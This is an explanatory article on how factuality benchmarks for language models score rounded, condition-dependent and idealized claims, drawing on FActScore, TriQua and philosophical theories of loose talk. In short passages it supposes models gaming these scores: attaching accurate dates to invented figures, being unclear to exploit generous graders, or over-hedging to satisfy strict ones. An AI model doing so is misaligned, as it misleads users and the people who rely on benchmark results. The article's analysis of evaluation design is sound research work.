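# Scoring the factuality of approximate, scope-dependent and idealized claims

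## What a factuality score measures and where unstated context enters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Researchers call the false or unsupported statements hallucinations and count them with factuality benchmarks. Such a benchmark consists of a set of questions, a model's answers, and a procedure for deciding which parts of the answers are right. The result is usually a percentage, which developers publish when they release a model and researchers use to compare models or test methods for reducing errors.

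Most of the procedures mark a statement either right or wrong, but many ordinary statements don't fit neatly into either category. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 88 °C in La Paz, at an altitude of 3,600 m. A chatbot that tells a student "water boils at 100 °C" is repeating the textbook. Whoever designs the score decides whether that counts as a hallucination, and the decision applies to every similar statement in thousands of answers.

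### Splitting an answer and checking the parts

An evaluator usually splits an answer into short statements (claims), finds evidence that bears on each, grades each against the evidence, and averages the grades. The grader is the person or model that decides whether a claim is true, and the hallucination rate is the share of claims (or of answers) that the grader marks as false or unsupported.

The method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split answers because whole sentences turned out to be too coarse: a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. A single verdict on the whole text is coarser still, since a biography with one wrong date gets the same zero as a biography that is invented from end to end. Their score for an answer *y*, given a knowledge source such as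 Wikipedia, is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of all claims in } y}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts that the model answers at all. If an answer contains ten claims and the source supports seven, it scores 70%, and its claim-level hallucination rate is 30%.

Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split the texts into claims, and a second group checked each claim against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic grader, a language model that reads retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. It was less dependable on individual claims, but wrongly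 accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an average.

Small choices in how claims are counted can change a factuality score considerably. The annotators could also label a claim irrelevant, and the published figures add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85% for the same text.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is "undebatable", every claim has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because they consist largely of specific, checkable facts, and they warn against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable. The first assumption can fail even for ordinary statements. For example, two careful graders can disagree about whether a page that gives Everest's height as 8,849 m supports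 the claim "Everest is 8,800 m high", although neither has misread anything.

Later systems changed every step of the 2023 outline but still recognizably follow it. SAFE gathers its evidence from web searches, rewrites vague references and drops claims that look irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) relays a criticism that this filter also removes many checkable claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriScore as a metric that first separates verifiable from unverifiable content. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence with a single agent that groups related claims and reuses evidence, and *LLMpedia* (2026) counts refuted claims separately from claims with insufficient evidence.

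### Rates per claim and rates per answer

A claim-level rate is the share of claims that fail, while an answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one failure. The answer-level rate is usually higher. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim.

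The gap could have been much wider. On average, o3 made roughly nine claims per response, 7.7 of them correct, and if errors were independent across claims, about 70% of responses would contain at least one. The second figure is lower partly because it covers only major errors, and probably also because many of the errors are concentrated in a few bad responses.

The two rates need not improve at the same pace either. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The prompts came from conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines its "response-level hallucination rate" by whether the model makes any error. This choice matters a lot for roughly true statements. If a grader fails one rounded number in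 a response of ten claims, the claim-level rate for that response rises by ten percentage points, but the whole response counts as a hallucination at the response level.

Unanswered questions complicate both rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and o4-mini 24%. Their error rates were 26% and 75%, because the first model declined to answer 52% of the questions and the second only 1%. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the error rates are about 54% and 76%. FActScore likewise leaves out prompts the model declines.

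### Supported by a reference, or true

A grader can ask two different things about a claim. Reference faithfulness is the criterion that a given reference must support everything in the answer. Factual correctness is the criterion that nothing in the answer may be false, whether or not the reference mentions it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two as rules for labelling an answer *a* against a set of reference answers *R*, where 1 means "hallucinated":

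$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

The notation *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference *R* gives sufficient evidence for the claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts the claim. An answer fails under the first rule if the reference does not address it, but fails under the second only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false detail.

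Suppose the question is where Galileo was born, the reference is "Pisa", and the model answers "in Pisa, in 1564". The year is true but absent from the reference, so the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the reference. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives an example in which the reference is wrong. If the source passage contains the sentence "water has a smell", a summary with "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination, although the statement is true. A summary that repeated the source's error would be faithful to the source but false.

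Users often want faithfulness in summaries, but in open question answering it can distort the count of hallucinations. To test how much of this distortion comes from true extra detail, Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from answers that a grader had labelled under a faithfulness-style prompt, then had the answers graded again. Among answers that human annotators considered correct, the share wrongly marked as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so elaboration accounts for much but not all of the over-marking.

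Their second rule fails any answer that contradicts the reference, which is safe only if the reference is right and was meant to be read to the last digit. Whether an answer of 8,800 m contradicts a reference of 8,849 m depends on how exact each was meant to be, and the formula doesn't specify that.

FActScore measures faithfulness, with Wikipedia as the reference. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 43% of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another 23%, the annotators had to read the whole page, and often found that it omitted something it should have mentioned. One such claim, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, may well be true even though Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

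The word "hallucination" can refer to more than one criterion. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve it for output inconsistent with the model's training data or input. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, though that answer has been factually wrong since the 2024 Paris games. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, observe that the field has no single operational definition of hallucination. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

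### Approximation, scope and idealization

Three kinds of statement cause most of the difficulty, and they differ in what the speaker has left out.

An approximation gives a value close but not equal to the true one. It leaves out the margin of error, and adding "about" would often fix this. A scope-dependent claim holds only for some times, places, populations, definitions or conditions, and does not specify which. For example, "The shop is open" leaves out the day and hour. An idealization relies on a deliberately false assumption to make a statement or model simple and useful, as when a physics teacher ignores air resistance. It does not state the model within which it holds.

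These kinds of claim overlap. "All objects fall at the same rate" is an idealization when a teacher applies it to a classroom full of air, but it is true on the airless Moon, so one could also read it as a scope-dependent claim with an unstated condition. Roughly, the condition behind a scope-dependent claim holds somewhere the speaker has in mind, while a speaker who idealizes knows that the assumption fails in the case at hand and makes it anyway. Idealized claims can also be approximate. The rule that a pendulum's swing takes the same time at any width comes from a simplified equation, and it is a close approximation for narrow swings.

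A claim is ambiguous when it can be read in more than one way. "Georgia has about 11 million people" is true of the American state and false of the country, so the grader has to find out which one the speaker meant before judging whether the claim is true. A claim is vague when it uses a term with no sharp boundary. Even an exact survey of Everest won't establish the height at which a mountain becomes "very high". A plain error is a statement that no reasonable margin, condition or model would make true. The margin has to be reasonable because any number is right within a wide enough one.

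Even when an answer states its context, that context can be lost when a scoring system splits the answer into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," which specifies both year and territory. One of the systems it compares splits this into several pieces, including the bare claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, so the grader receives a claim that depends on an unstated year and territory. Splitting can also remove hedges. The splitting instructions in *LLMpedia* call for claims without hedging, and under such a rule "roughly 40,000 km" may well reach the grader as "40,000 km."

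That loss matters more under some definitions than others. Norman and colleagues count a false or unverified statement as a hallucination only if it comes "without qualifying language". Their examples cover uncertainty, such as a symptom that "could be" a sign of an illness, but not rounding or textbook physics. Still, under such a definition the verdict depends on qualifying words, which splitting tends to remove.

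### Ten statements for a school student

In the invented example below, a school student has asked a chatbot for some facts about science and scientists, and an evaluator has split the reply into ten claims.

| Statement | What is unstated or wrong | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo was born in 1564. | Nothing | True as it stands |
| He was born in Pisa. | Nothing, once "he" becomes "Galileo" | True as it stands |
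| Newton was born in 1643. | The calendar: it was 1642 in the one then used in England | Scope-dependent |
| Everest is 8,800 m high. | The rounding: the surveyed height is 8,849 m | Approximation |
| The Earth is 40,000 km around. | The rounding, and the route: 40,075 km along the equator, 40,008 km through the poles | Approximation |
| Water boils at 100 °C. | The air pressure, which is that at sea level | Scope-dependent |
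| All objects fall at the same rate. | The assumption that there is no air resistance | Idealization |
| A pendulum's swing takes the same time however wide it is. | The restriction to narrow swings: at 60° to either side it takes about 7% longer | Idealization |
| Metals are solid at room temperature. | The exceptions, of which mercury is the best known | Scope-dependent |
| Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. | The reason: the prize singled out his law of the photoelectric effect | Plain error |

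The sentence about metals is a generic, a generalization without a word like "all" or "most". People accept "birds fly" even though they know penguins don't, and they read the sentence about metals the same way. It counts as scope-dependent because it doesn't specify how many metals it covers.

Only the sentence about Einstein would mislead the student about what happened. A grader that can only label statements "true" or "false" must still label the seven statements between the one about Pisa and the one about Einstein, and the answer's hallucination rate depends mostly on how it labels them.

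## Choosing how strictly a statement must be true

How a grader labels a statement like "Everest is 8,800 m high" depends on how strictly the grader reads it. Philosophers of language have argued about such statements for decades. They call them loose talk, which means saying something that isn't strictly true but is close enough for the purpose at hand. They weren't proposing scoring rules, but we can turn each of their theories into an instruction for a grader, and the instructions lead to different verdicts on the same sentence. The Everest sentence is the test case throughout. The surveyed height is 8,849 m, so the sentence is 49 m off.

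### Strictly false but close enough

In *Pragmatic Halos*, Lasersohn (1999) imagines telling John that Mary arrived at three o'clock, when she arrived fifteen seconds after three. John would be unreasonable to complain, but Lasersohn thinks his complaint would be correct, because the statement was false. The speaker's defence is that it was close enough to the truth for practical purposes.

Lasersohn's main evidence is that sentences like "Although Mary arrived at three o'clock, she didn't arrive until slightly after three o'clock" sound contradictory. If an arrival just after three could make "Mary arrived at three" literally true, this sentence should have a sensible reading, and it doesn't seem to. "Although John is bald, he has some hair" is fine, however, because "bald" is vague, while "three o'clock" has a sharp boundary that listeners let speakers miss by a little.

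The halo is Lasersohn's device for specifying how much they may miss it by. The phrase "three o'clock" denotes a single instant, *i*. The context adds other instants whose difference from *i* nobody in the conversation cares about, say *j* and *k*, ordered by their closeness to *i*. Together the three form the phrase's pragmatic halo. Other words can have halos too, and the halo of a whole sentence comes from combining the members of its parts' halos in every possible way. If "three o'clock" is the only phrase here with more than one member in its halo, the sentence has three versions, one for each instant. Writing *A*(*t*) for "Mary arrived at *t*" and *H* for the halo in the given context,

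$$\text{true: } A(i) \qquad\qquad \text{close enough: } A(t) \text{ for some } t \in H$$

On this theory, the word "exactly" shrinks the halo, starting with the outermost members. It doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, since "three o'clock" already denotes the exact instant. Suppose Mary arrived at *k*, the farthest of the three. Then "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false but close enough. If "exactly" cuts the halo down to *i* and *j*, "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" is false and not close enough. The halo need not shrink to *i* alone, because even people who say "exactly three" rarely worry about milliseconds.

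What belongs in a halo depends on what matters in the context as well as on distance. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. "The townspeople are asleep" is close enough to true for them if a few insomniacs are up in their houses, but not if the few who are awake are standing guard. Halos therefore handle unstated exceptions as well as rounding. They also handle idealized shapes, since Lasersohn counts "the ball is spherical" as false if the ball is even slightly off from a perfect sphere.

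A grader who followed Lasersohn would mark "Everest is 8,800 m high" as false, but add that it is close enough wherever 49 m makes no difference. A benchmark with only two labels can't record both judgments, so its designers must choose whether to count every rounded figure as a hallucination or only those where the rounding matters.

Negative statements cause trouble for both strict truth and halos. In *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, Carter gives the example of Lena, who arrived at 9:02. "Lena didn't arrive at nine o'clock" is strictly true, but anyone who heard it would think she came at quite a different time. A strict grader, which seems the cautious choice, therefore passes a misleading claim. Halos make matters worse. If "not" is applied to each version of the sentence in turn, the result counts as close enough to true whenever there is some time near nine at which Lena did not arrive,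 and there always is. A grader told to accept any claim that a slightly different number would make true has the same fault. It would accept the false claim "Everest is not 8,849 m high" because Everest is not 8,850 m high.

### Standards that vary with the occasion

J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), discussed the sentence "France is hexagonal". He thought it might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and called it a rough description rather than a true or false one. David Lewis used the same example in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). He compared a conversation to a baseball game, with a score that records what the participants take for granted, including how precise they have to be. Lewis wrote: "What is true enough on one occasion is not true enough on another" (quoted in Wilson and Sperber, *Truthfulness and Relevance*, 2002). The standard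 can also shift during a conversation, and Lewis thought it went up more easily than it came down.

Charles Travis went further and argued that a statement's truth depends on the occasion of speaking, which he calls occasion-sensitivity. In his best-known example, Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. She speaks the truth when she tells a photographer that the leaves are green, but not when she says it to a botanist who needs green leaves for a study of their chemistry. The words, their ordinary meanings and the leaves are the same both times.

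For a grader who follows Lewis, whether it is true that Everest is 8,800 m high depends on the conversation. The claim is true enough if a student wanted to know whether Everest is higher than K2, which is 8,611 m high, but not if the student asked what the latest survey found. A grader who sees only the claim can't work out which standard applies, and on Travis's view the claim alone has no truth value.

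A fixed margin of so many metres either way can't work as the standard for all loose talk, and Wilson and Sperber give two reasons why. The first is that people often tolerate error in only one direction. If a lecture announced for five o'clock starts at ten past, the audience doesn't feel misled, but people who arrive at five do if it started at ten to. The tolerance is reversed for the end of the lecture. The heights of mountains can work the same way. A pilot who has to clear an 8,849 m summit can safely take its height to be 8,900 m but not 8,800 m, although 8,800 m is more accurate by two metres.

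Their other reason is that many loosely used words have no scale of precision. Someone with a cold who says "I need a Kleenex" will be happy with another brand of tissue, even though other brands aren't Kleenex to any degree.

### A fixed meaning and a varying message

Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore replied to Travis and other contextualists in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They defend semantic minimalism, the view that only a short list of words, such as "I", "here" and "that", change in content from one context to another. A sentence without such words expresses the same proposition in every context, although the many further things a speaker conveys by uttering it can vary. On this view, Pia's two remarks express the same proposition but convey different ones.

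The natural scoring rule grades the proposition and the message separately. "Everest is 8,800 m high" would get "false" for the proposition if the number is read strictly, and "true" for the message that Everest is roughly that high. Minimalism itself doesn't settle how strictly to read the number. Grading the proposition is useful in practice because the grade doesn't depend on the conversation, so two graders who see only the claim should be able to agree on it.

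Its drawback is that it may grade something nobody meant. *Truth and imprecision*, by Armstrong, raises this kind of objection to Lasersohn, who also separates the literal meaning from the message. If "6:00" denotes a single instant, then nobody who said that a bell rang at six has ever spoken the literal truth, because a bell takes longer than an instant to ring. Armstrong thinks that a theory of meaning should count what ordinary speakers say as true much of the time, and that a literal meaning which neither speaker nor listener cares about has lost its connection with how people use the words. A benchmark that used a strict enough reading would have the odd result of failing practically every clock time in every answer.

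### The question behind the statement

Wilson and Sperber argue that listeners expect relevance rather than literal truth. In their technical sense, an utterance is more relevant the more worthwhile true conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to draw them. A student who hears "the lecture starts at five o'clock" concludes that it's time to leave the library at 4:45 and that it will be too late to go shopping afterwards. Both conclusions are true even if the lecturer begins at 5:05. The student could also conclude, falsely, that the lecture will be under way by 5:01, but is unlikely to do so because nothing the student cares about follows from it. A radio technician who has to broadcast the lecture live will draw that conclusion, so the technician needs a more precise statement.

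As a scoring rule, this means the grader works out which conclusions the person asking would draw and checks those. The claim that Everest is 8,800 m high passes if the student asked whether it is higher than K2, because the student would correctly conclude that it is. The claim fails if the student asked how much higher, because the student would conclude 189 m when the true difference is 238 m. The rule also explains the pilot's one-sided tolerance without a special provision.

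The drawback is that graders have to guess what people will do with an answer, and they may guess differently. Armstrong raises a deeper worry. People normally learn things from strangers without first checking whether those strangers care about the truth. If speakers owe their listeners only relevance, it's hard to see why listeners are entitled to do that. The same worry applies to benchmarks, because people consult a hallucination rate largely to find out how far they can take a model's statements at face value.

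Later theories start from literal truth and allow looser readings depending on the conversation. On Hoek's theory in *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* (2019), a loose reading arises when listeners adjust a statement so that it bears on the question under discussion. Hoek stresses that the loose reading need not be weaker than the literal one, as the sentence about Lena not arriving at nine also shows.

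Carter makes the idea precise. Two possible situations count as equivalent in a conversation if they differ only in ways that don't matter to its aims. Suppose Pyotr leaves New York at 8 am and drives 796 miles to Chicago in 12 hours and 15 minutes. If the question is when he arrived, "he drove 800 miles" is acceptable and "he arrived at 8 pm" isn't. If the question is how many miles he added to the car's mileage, it's the other way round. If *R* is the relation of equivalence, a simple positive statement *φ* communicates that the actual situation is one of

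$$C_R(\varphi) = \{\, w : w \mathrel{R} w' \text{ for some } w' \text{ in which } \varphi \text{ is literally true} \,\}$$

A negative statement communicates the complement of this set, so "Lena didn't arrive at nine" rules out 9:02 as well as nine sharp. This solves the problem with halos and negation. The word "exactly" changes *R* itself, by making differences matter that didn't matter before. That is why "Lena arrived at nine, but not at nine exactly" sounds fine, while "Lena didn't arrive at nine exactly, but she arrived at nine" sounds wrong, because its first half has already raised the standard.

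A grader who follows Carter passes "Everest is 8,800 m high" whenever the 49 m difference is irrelevant to the question, and fails "Everest is not 8,800 m high" in the same conversation. A strict reading would reverse both verdicts. Carter also notes that after even a plain "Pyotr drove 796 miles", it is unacceptable to say that he drove 800. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has just given Everest's height as 8,849 m can't then call it 8,800 m, and a grader who sees the claims one at a time won't notice the problem.

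In *Interval-based Dynamics of Loose Talk*, Siu objects that Carter's method goes wrong when people calculate with rounded figures. Suppose only whole centimetres matter, and Mary is 180 cm tall and Peter 90 cm. It seems to follow that Mary is exactly twice as tall as Peter. Carter's method starts from exact heights that make this comparison literally true, such as 181 cm and 90.5 cm, and then loosens them to the nearest centimetre. This gives 181 cm and 91 cm, so the method accepts "exactly twice as tall" for heights that are not in that ratio.

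Siu proposes that a number literally denotes an interval, whose width depends on the level of precision. To the nearest centimetre, "180 cm" covers heights from 179.5 up to 180.5 cm, so someone 180.3 cm tall is literally 180 cm tall. Comparisons use the midpoints of the intervals. Siu mentions a web page that gives 128 million dollars for one US immigration agency and 12.8 billion, "exactly 100 times as much", for two others. The unrounded second figure was 12.84 billion, which makes the ratio about 100.3. A grader who recalculates from the unrounded figure will mark "exactly 100 times" as false, while one who follows Siu will mark it as true.

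The interval view has an awkward result of its own, which Siu accepts. If Mary is 180.8 cm tall and Peter is 90.4 cm, she is exactly twice his height, but in whole centimetres they are 181 and 90, so the claim that she is twice his height comes out false. The view also makes whether the Everest sentence is true depend on the precision chosen. To the nearest hundred metres, "8,800 m" covers 8,750 up to 8,850 m, which just includes 8,849 m, so the sentence is literally true, but to the nearest ten metres it is false.

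### Whether strictness is the default

Bolinger and Sandgren argue in *Strictly Speaking* that strict interpretation isn't neutral. If they are right, a designer who can't choose among these theories can't stay neutral by reading everything strictly. They criticize philosophical arguments that most of our ordinary statements are false because they are false on the strictest interpretation of an expression. That conclusion follows only if the strictest interpretation is correct, or at least has priority until someone gives a reason against it. A benchmark that counts every rounded figure as a hallucination relies on the same assumption.

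Bolinger and Sandgren see no reason to grant that priority. What words mean depends on how people use them to communicate, and people communicate perfectly well while using many words loosely. Suppose a hiker warns a friend not to drink from a stagnant pool, and a companion points out that wind is causing slight currents, so the water isn't quite stagnant. The hiker can agree that the companion is right, strictly speaking, and still stand by the warning.

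Other cases call for the strict reading. Someone who complains of "arthritis in my thigh" means the word as doctors use it, and will take the statement back on learning that arthritis affects only joints. Bolinger and Sandgren give two signs of such deference to experts: speaking strictly wouldn't defeat the speaker's purpose, and the speaker would change their usage if corrected. Deference doesn't always lead to the strictest sense, though. A botanist who tells the neighbours that the brownies contain nuts is using "nuts" as the neighbours do, to include peanuts.

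On this account, "Everest is 8,800 m high" is simply true when a chatbot is helping a child put mountains in order. But "According to the latest survey, Everest is 8,800 m high" is false, because the speaker has deferred to the surveyors.

The best argument for strictness is probably stability, since a standard that shifts with every conversation is hard to apply thousands of times. Bolinger and Sandgren respond to a version of this argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who holds that most statements of the form "if you dropped that glass, it would shatter" are false, because physics always leaves some tiny chance that it wouldn't. They agree that something must keep meanings stable, but a shared public standard can do that without being the strictest available. A designer can likewise fix a looser standard in advance and publish it. Hájek's example also shows that hedging can mislead.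 A toddler who is told that the glass "would very likely shatter" could reasonably conclude that this glass is unusually tough. A model that learns to hedge every statement to satisfy a strict grader may mislead people in the same way.

Armstrong asks how loose talk fits with the norm that one should assert only what one takes to be true. Someone who knows that 7,998 people came to a rally and says "8,000 people attended" seems to break this norm. Wilson and Sperber give up the norm, while Lasersohn applies it to the message instead of the literal meaning. Armstrong applies it to literal meaning but denies that a sentence has only one literal meaning in a given context. "The bell rang at 6:00" may have several admissible interpretations, each with a slightly different interval for "6:00". An assertion of the sentence is true if at least one of these interpretations is true, and false only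 if all of them are false. On this account, the person who rounds to 8,000 speaks truly and follows the norm.

A grader who follows Armstrong marks the Everest sentence true as long as rounding to the nearest hundred is among the admissible interpretations. The rule is generous, since one true interpretation is enough. If the designer doesn't limit which interpretations are admissible, models can score higher by being unclear.

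Much of this dispute is about whether speakers would take a loose statement back. Armstrong grants that someone corrected about the rally might well answer "OK, fine, you're right", which suggests that the original statement was false. Bolinger and Sandgren's hiker concedes nothing. Both are judgments about invented dialogues, and speakers may simply be more willing to concede the point about a rounded figure than about a word like "stagnant". Lasersohn asked a number of informants about cases of this kind and found that their answers varied by word. They rejected, by about ten to one, the idea that a ball could be spherical yet oblong, but all of them agreed that a yard could be triangular with rounded corners. One explained that "spherical" was more of a technical term. Applying a single level of strictness to every word would conflict with these speakers' judgments.

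### What people say and what they accept

Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, tested loose talk by asking strangers in France for the time. They counted how many answers were multiples of five minutes. One accurate answer in five would be a multiple of five anyway, so they estimated the share of people who round as

$$\text{rounders} = \frac{\text{percentage of answers in multiples of five} - 20}{80}$$

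When asked the time at the entrance to a science university in Paris, 98% of 49 students with analogue watches and 65.8% of 38 students with digital watches gave a multiple of five minutes. One in five exact times is a multiple of five anyway, so an estimated 97% and 57% were rounding. Reading "3:08" off a digital display is less work than converting it to "ten past three", so laziness doesn't explain why more than half of the students with digital watches rounded.

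In a shopping centre in Lille, an experimenter asked people with analogue watches for the time. When he also told them that his own watch was going wrong and held it visibly in his hand, 49% rounded their answer, compared with 94% when he asked only the question. In the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenters mentioned an appointment at a certain time. Among people whose answer put the appointment 16 to 30 minutes away, 97% rounded, compared with 75% of those whose answer put it 14 minutes away or less.

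Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more to speakers than strict truth. Their experiments show that many people adjust their precision to what the other person seems to need, even when nobody tells them what that is. But the results don't show which theory is right, because Lewis, Carter and Armstrong also let the acceptable precision vary with the purpose, and some wearers of digital watches may have rounded out of habit. In *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (2008), Gibbs and Bryant tested the same hypothesis in four more experiments and also analyzed people's hesitations and delays. All of these experiments examined what speakers say, and none tested whether the person who wanted the time considered "ten past three" true.

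Studies of comprehension come closer to the grader's task. *Straight enough* (Ronderos, Noveck and Falkum, 2024) tested how people understand adjectives such as "straight", which strictly apply only at the end of a scale. In the first experiment, native English speakers chose the picture that best matched a written sentence. With no context, they accepted only small departures from the strict meaning, and took longer when they did accept one. In the second experiment, a short context led participants to expect either high or low precision. When they expected low precision, they accepted much larger departures, although precise readings were still faster overall. In a third experiment, participants read sentences at their own pace, and imprecise readings again took longer.

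Ronderos and colleagues take the delay as evidence that the strict standard is part of the word's meaning. That favours Lasersohn's account over theories that give the strict reading no special place. A score still need not use the strict reading, because the same participants accepted looser readings when the context allowed.

Ronderos and colleagues review two earlier studies that seem to disagree sharply. Syrett and colleagues (2010) asked adults for "the full one" when neither of two jars was full, and 88% rejected both jars. The rejection rate was the same in an experiment with "straight". Bambini and colleagues (2013) found that people accepted approximations such as "That land is flat" 87% of the time. Ronderos and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation is how far each description departs from the literal meaning, since calling a half-empty jar full requires more tolerance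 than calling a slightly bent line straight.

If these results carry over from pictures and adjectives to written claims about facts, graders who see "Everest is 8,800 m high" on its own will mark it wrong more often than graders who also see the student's question. Giving graders isolated claims would then raise the measured hallucination rate even if the answers stayed the same. The participants weren't grading chatbots, so we can't estimate the size of the effect from these studies.

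### Standards written for AI

Two papers from 2021 set out standards of truth for AI systems. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions designed to lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. They count a statement as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within a religion or folk tradition is false. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Their rule works well against superstition because it specifies which world a statement is about, but it doesn't specify how close to 8,849 m a figure for Everest's height has to be.

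*TruthfulQA* also allows truth scores between 0 and 1. Lin, Hilton and Evans interpret a statement's score as the probability that it is true, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Probabilities suit claims on which the evidence is divided, but they fit rounded figures badly, since nobody doubts the height of Everest. A grader who gives "Everest is 8,800 m high" a score of 0.9 presumably means that it is nearly true, not that it is very likely true. An average over many claims would mix the two meanings.

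The other paper, *Truthful AI*, by Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, argues that society could hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than people, and could raise those standards over time. Its initial proposal is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. An evaluator can apply this standard without establishing whether a model intended to deceive, but must first decide how strictly a statement must be true. A chatbot that says 8,800 m could easily have given the surveyed height, so whether its statement is negligent depends on whether it counts as false. Raising the standard over time also complicates comparisons. If a benchmark's second edition has a stricter rule for figures than its first, an unchanged model will appear to hallucinate more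 unless someone regrades the old answers by the new rule.

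## Splitting an answer into claims without losing their conditions

Whatever the standard of truth, the grader scores the splitter's claims, which can differ from what the chatbot wrote. For example, if the chatbot correctly writes "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C" and the splitter shortens it to "Water boils at 100 °C", a strict grader may fail the claim for lacking a condition that the chatbot supplied.

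Splitting can also hide errors. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false, because her physics prize came in 1903 and the 1911 prize was for chemistry. But a splitter could turn the sentence into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", which are both true. Splitting it this way lowers the sentence's hallucination rate from 100% to zero.

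Researchers call splitting an answer into claims "decomposition." The usual way to restore context lost in the split is "decontextualization," which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand and check it without the surrounding text.

### One sentence split three ways

Liu and colleagues compare three systems on the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker (2024) breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object. VeriScore (2024) produces ordinary sentences that keep their modifiers. Their own system, TriQua, puts the core statement in a base triple and attaches each condition to it as a separate qualifier.

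Suppose a chatbot had written "2006" instead of "2026" and got the rest right.

| System | What the grader judges | Score when only the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three separate triples: France has a population of 64.5 million; that figure dates from 2006; that figure excludes overseas departments | 2 of 3 if the bare population claim passes, otherwise 1 of 3 |
| VeriScore | One sentence containing both conditions | 0 of 1 |
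| TriQua | One base triple with the year and the exclusion attached | 2 of 3 |

RefChecker keeps all the information here, but it puts the conditions in separate triples from the population claim. If the grader judges the triples one at a time, a page that counts the overseas departments will seem to contradict that claim.

TriQua avoids this because its grader sees the base triple and all its qualifiers together. The grader decides whether the evidence supports the whole fact and, if it doesn't, lists the parts that failed. The scoring program then counts the base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another:

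$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported units}}{\text{number of all units}}$$

The program counts a condition only once when several claims share it. For example, a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians may produce one fact for each trophy, both with the club attached. That makes four units, but the program merges the two copies of the club condition and divides by three.

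### Whether a wrong condition deserves partial credit

VeriScore's zero seems right for the France sentence, although Liu and colleagues consider it unfair because one wrong modifier denies an otherwise correct statement any credit. France's population depends on the year and the territory counted, so someone who reads that it had 64.5 million people in 2006 has learned something false, and correctly excluding the overseas departments doesn't make it less false.

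The error could be in either the year or the figure. If the grader marks the figure wrong, the base triple fails, both qualifiers pass, and the score is still 2 of 3. By the same arithmetic, "As of 2026, France has a population of 90 million, excluding overseas departments" can score 67%, while "France has a population of 90 million" scores zero. A model could therefore raise its score by attaching accurate dates to invented figures.

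Partial credit makes more sense for events. If a chatbot writes that Alice played for Team B in 2008 and she actually played there in 2009, it's still right that she played for Team B. One way to tell whether partial credit is appropriate is to delete the wrong condition and check whether what remains follows from the original answer and is true. Alice's case passes this test, but definitions fail it. For example, TriQua's instructions split a definition of convex functions into the base triple "a real-valued function is called convex" and a qualifier that gives the condition. If a chatbot got the condition backwards, its definition would be wrong, but it could still earn 1 of 2 for the base triple, which on its own means that every real-valued function is convex.

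For a hallucination rate, it is safer to pass or fail each claim together with its conditions. The failed parts are still worth recording so that developers can see whether a model tends to get dates or figures wrong.

### TriQua's tests

Liu and colleagues tested the three systems on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data. Human annotators had already checked the facts in each biography, so the team compared each system's score with the share of facts the annotators found supported. They repeated the comparison with five language models doing the splitting and grading.

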